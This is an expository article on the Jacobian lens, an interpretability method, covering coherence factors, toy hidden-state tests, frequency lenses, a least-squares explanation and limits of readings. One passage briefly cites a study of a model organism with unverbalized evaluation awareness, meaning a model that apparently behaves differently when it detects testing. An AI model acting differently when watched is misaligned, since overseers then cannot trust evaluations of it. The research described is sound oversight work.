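An average of matrices can behave unlike any of them. Suppose that in one context, the remaining layers triple the first coordinate and set the second to zero, while in another they triple the second and set the first to zero. Each matrix passes on only one coordinate, but their average multiplies both by 1.5. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open language models and found that the average matrix was unlike the individual ones. They therefore asked which directions still have a large effect after averaging.

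### Large, steady and consistent effects

Take two contexts and two lags, and suppose that every effect is a positive or negative number along the same output direction:

| Direction | Context 1, lags 1 and 2 | Context 2, lags 1 and 2 | Average size | Size after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4, 4 | −4, −4 | 4 | 0 |

Direction A has the smallest effects but the largest average. Averaging removes two thirds of B's strength because its effect changes sign from one position to the next. C has a strong and steady effect in each context, but its effects in the two contexts cancel.

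Ostrow and colleagues turn this into three factors for any direction v of length one:

- **Magnitude**, a(v), is the average length of K(c, τ)v over all contexts and lags.
- **Lag coherence**, ρ_lag(v), is the fraction of this length that remains after averaging the vectors over lags within each context.
- **Context coherence**, ρ_context(v), is the fraction of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts.

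For B, these are 3, 1/3 and 1, which multiply to 1. In general, the length of M_l v is the product of the three factors, so the largest singular value of the lens matrix is

σ_1 = max over v of ρ_context(v) · ρ_lag(v) · a(v)

The direction that achieves this maximum is the one the lens amplifies most. Each later singular direction maximises the same product among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. A word's direction is a weighted sum of these singular directions. A singular direction gets more weight when its singular value is large and its effect lines up with the word's unembedding vector.

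The formula holds for any network, because each factor's denominator cancels the previous factor's numerator. It therefore doesn't show that a language model's concepts have high coherence, so we have to measure whether they do.

The lens should probably pick up a document's topic, which affects many later words in a similar way, more readily than a word's part of speech, which mostly affects its immediate neighbours. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange". Ostrow and colleagues attribute this to lag coherence, because the instruction applies at every position of the copied sentence. Their explanation is plausible, but they gave it after the result was known.

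They also prove that a direction can have a large weight in the lens no matter how little the model's vectors vary along it. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the few word directions active at a time explain at most 10 percent of the variation in a model's vectors. The theory is compatible with that figure but doesn't predict it, since 90 percent would be equally compatible.

### A test with hidden states

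Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a hidden Markov model, a random process whose states are only partly visible, because it let them set each factor. The model has three hidden states, each on its own ring of eight places. At every step, each state has probability λ of moving a fixed number of places, plus some random jitter. Otherwise, it jumps to a random place. Each token shows all three states with probability 0.2 and is blank otherwise, so a good predictor has to remember what it last saw.

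The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, a simple calculation whose Jacobian has an exact formula. In this formula, a revealed state affects later predictions less and less, and has no effect after the next reveal. The formula gives a predicted weight for each hidden state in the lens. The researchers then trained two-layer transformers on the same data and checked whether the transformers' lenses ranked the hidden states in the predicted order.

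In the first test, the states differed only in their persistence λ, and in the second, only in their speed around the ring. The third test used states with two values, and the token sometimes showed the opposite value. The previous token indicated whether the value was reversed, so the same token could push the prediction in either direction.

| What differed | Settings | Predicted factor | Order in the transformers |
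|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence λ | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | a = 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 | As predicted in every run |
| Places moved per step | 0, 2, 4 | ρ_lag = 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted, except in one run at one layer |
| How often the token was reversed | 50%, 12.5%, 0% | ρ_context = 0, 0.75, 1 | As predicted, but with more noise |

The theory also predicts when two hidden states swap places in the ranking. By its formula, a state with λ = 0.95 that moves a quarter of the way around the ring at each step has the same weight as a stationary state with λ of about 0.65. The Bayes filter matched these predictions closely, while the transformers were off by up to about 0.07.

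The theory is less accurate about the factors themselves. For the token reversed half the time, it predicts a context coherence of 0, but the value in the transformers was much higher. Some of the lens directions also matched other features of the task, such as whether the latest token was blank. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models on tasks that were easy to learn. A more direct test would be to measure the three factors for word directions in a real language model and compare them with those for other directions.

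### Lenses for faster changes

Averaging over later positions keeps the part of an effect that stays constant from token to token. In signal processing terms, that is the part with frequency zero. Ostrow and colleagues define a family of lenses for other frequencies ω by multiplying each term by a rotating factor before averaging:

M_l(ω) = average over contexts and lags of e^(−iωτ) K(c, τ)

At ω = 0 this is the ordinary average. At ω = π the factor alternates between −1 and 1, so effects that change sign at every token add up and constant effects mostly cancel. In the table above, the ω = π lens would give B a weight of 3 and A a weight of 0.

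In the toy task, each hidden state had the most weight when ω matched its speed around the ring. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that such lenses could separate fast-changing information, such as syntax, from slow-changing information, such as topic. They showed this for only one training run and haven't tried it on language models.

### The least-squares explanation

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had already proposed a different explanation in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. Linear regression can be used to predict the average of the final-layer vectors at the current and later positions from the vector h(l, j). By Stein's lemma, if the vectors at layer l follow a Gaussian distribution, the least-squares slope of this regression equals the average Jacobian. The lens would then be the best linear predictor of that average.

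The Gaussian condition matters because the average derivative and the least-squares slope can differ without it. For example, f(h) = h³ has derivative 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best slope is 1 because f(h) equals h at both points.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer vectors are far from Gaussian, with a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the error this causes. In Qwen3 8B, they found that both this error and the error from using a linear formula shrink towards the output, and they offer this as a reason why the lens fails in early layers. The objection is therefore about how large the error is in the layers where people use the lens.

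The tuned lens, a related method, trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On a question that leads to "red" by way of "Mars", the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" in the middle layers, whereas the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the depth onwards. Nanda explains that a fitted map also learns what later layers usually compute from a concept, while a derivative only reflects the effect of a tiny increase in that concept. The different readings hint that the fitted slope and the derivative are not nearly equal, but the comparison is imperfect because the tuned lens fits the prediction at the same position rather than an average over later ones.

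### Which positions the average hides

The lens uses one matrix for all pairs of positions, but a few pairs contribute most of that matrix. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3 8B. Some of the strongest effects went from a position to itself or its close neighbours. The rest involved a few special positions, which either affected many later positions or were affected by many earlier ones.

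They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted how often an expected intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The table gives the average number of layer-and-position cells in which it was, over six tasks:

| Pairs used to build the lens | Cells showing the concept |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
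| Later positions only | 15.0 |

Discarding the weaker pairs helped, up to a point. The last two rows also show a gap in Ostrow and colleagues' theory, whose lags start at 1 and so leave out the effect on the same position. Same-position pairs are only 128 of the 8,256 pairs in a 128-token text, yet leaving them out hurt more than using only them. Nanda, by contrast, attributes most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens to later positions, based on Gurnee and colleagues' tests. Both may be right, since the models and measures differ.

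### How far to trust a reading

Gurnee and colleagues did their work at Anthropic, which invited Nanda to review it. Nanda found the main results convincing and reproduced the core ones in Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from 25 texts. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

Other tests show smaller benefits. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that the model Minerva 7B had suppressed. In the later middle layers, the Jacobian lens found them in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens readings to predict when a model would emit a particular marker. With Anthropic's word list, the median score over four benchmarks was 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. With a longer list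 it was 0.717, so the choice of words can matter a great deal.

Gurnee and colleagues note several limitations of the lens. It covers only concepts with a one-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some readings make no sense to people. The researchers also use the lens to argue that models have something like a "global workspace", a small set of representations available for both reasoning and report, but the lens doesn't depend on that claim.

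A correct reading can also be irrelevant to the model's current task. When Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the task was to continue the passage or to name an author who wrote in its language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish.

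### From a reading back to its source

The lens describes what a vector tends to cause later, averaged over other texts. It doesn't show which earlier position a concept came from. If the lens shows "spider" at the last word of a question, the concept could have come from "webs", "spins", or both. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified what brings a concept into the vectors the lens reads.

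The "spider" direction gives backpropagation a target, so the methods from earlier sections can help here. One can then test the highest-scoring positions by patching or cutting attention. To find where the concept goes next, one can use the Jacobian for this text, which keeps each later position separate, instead of the average Jacobian.
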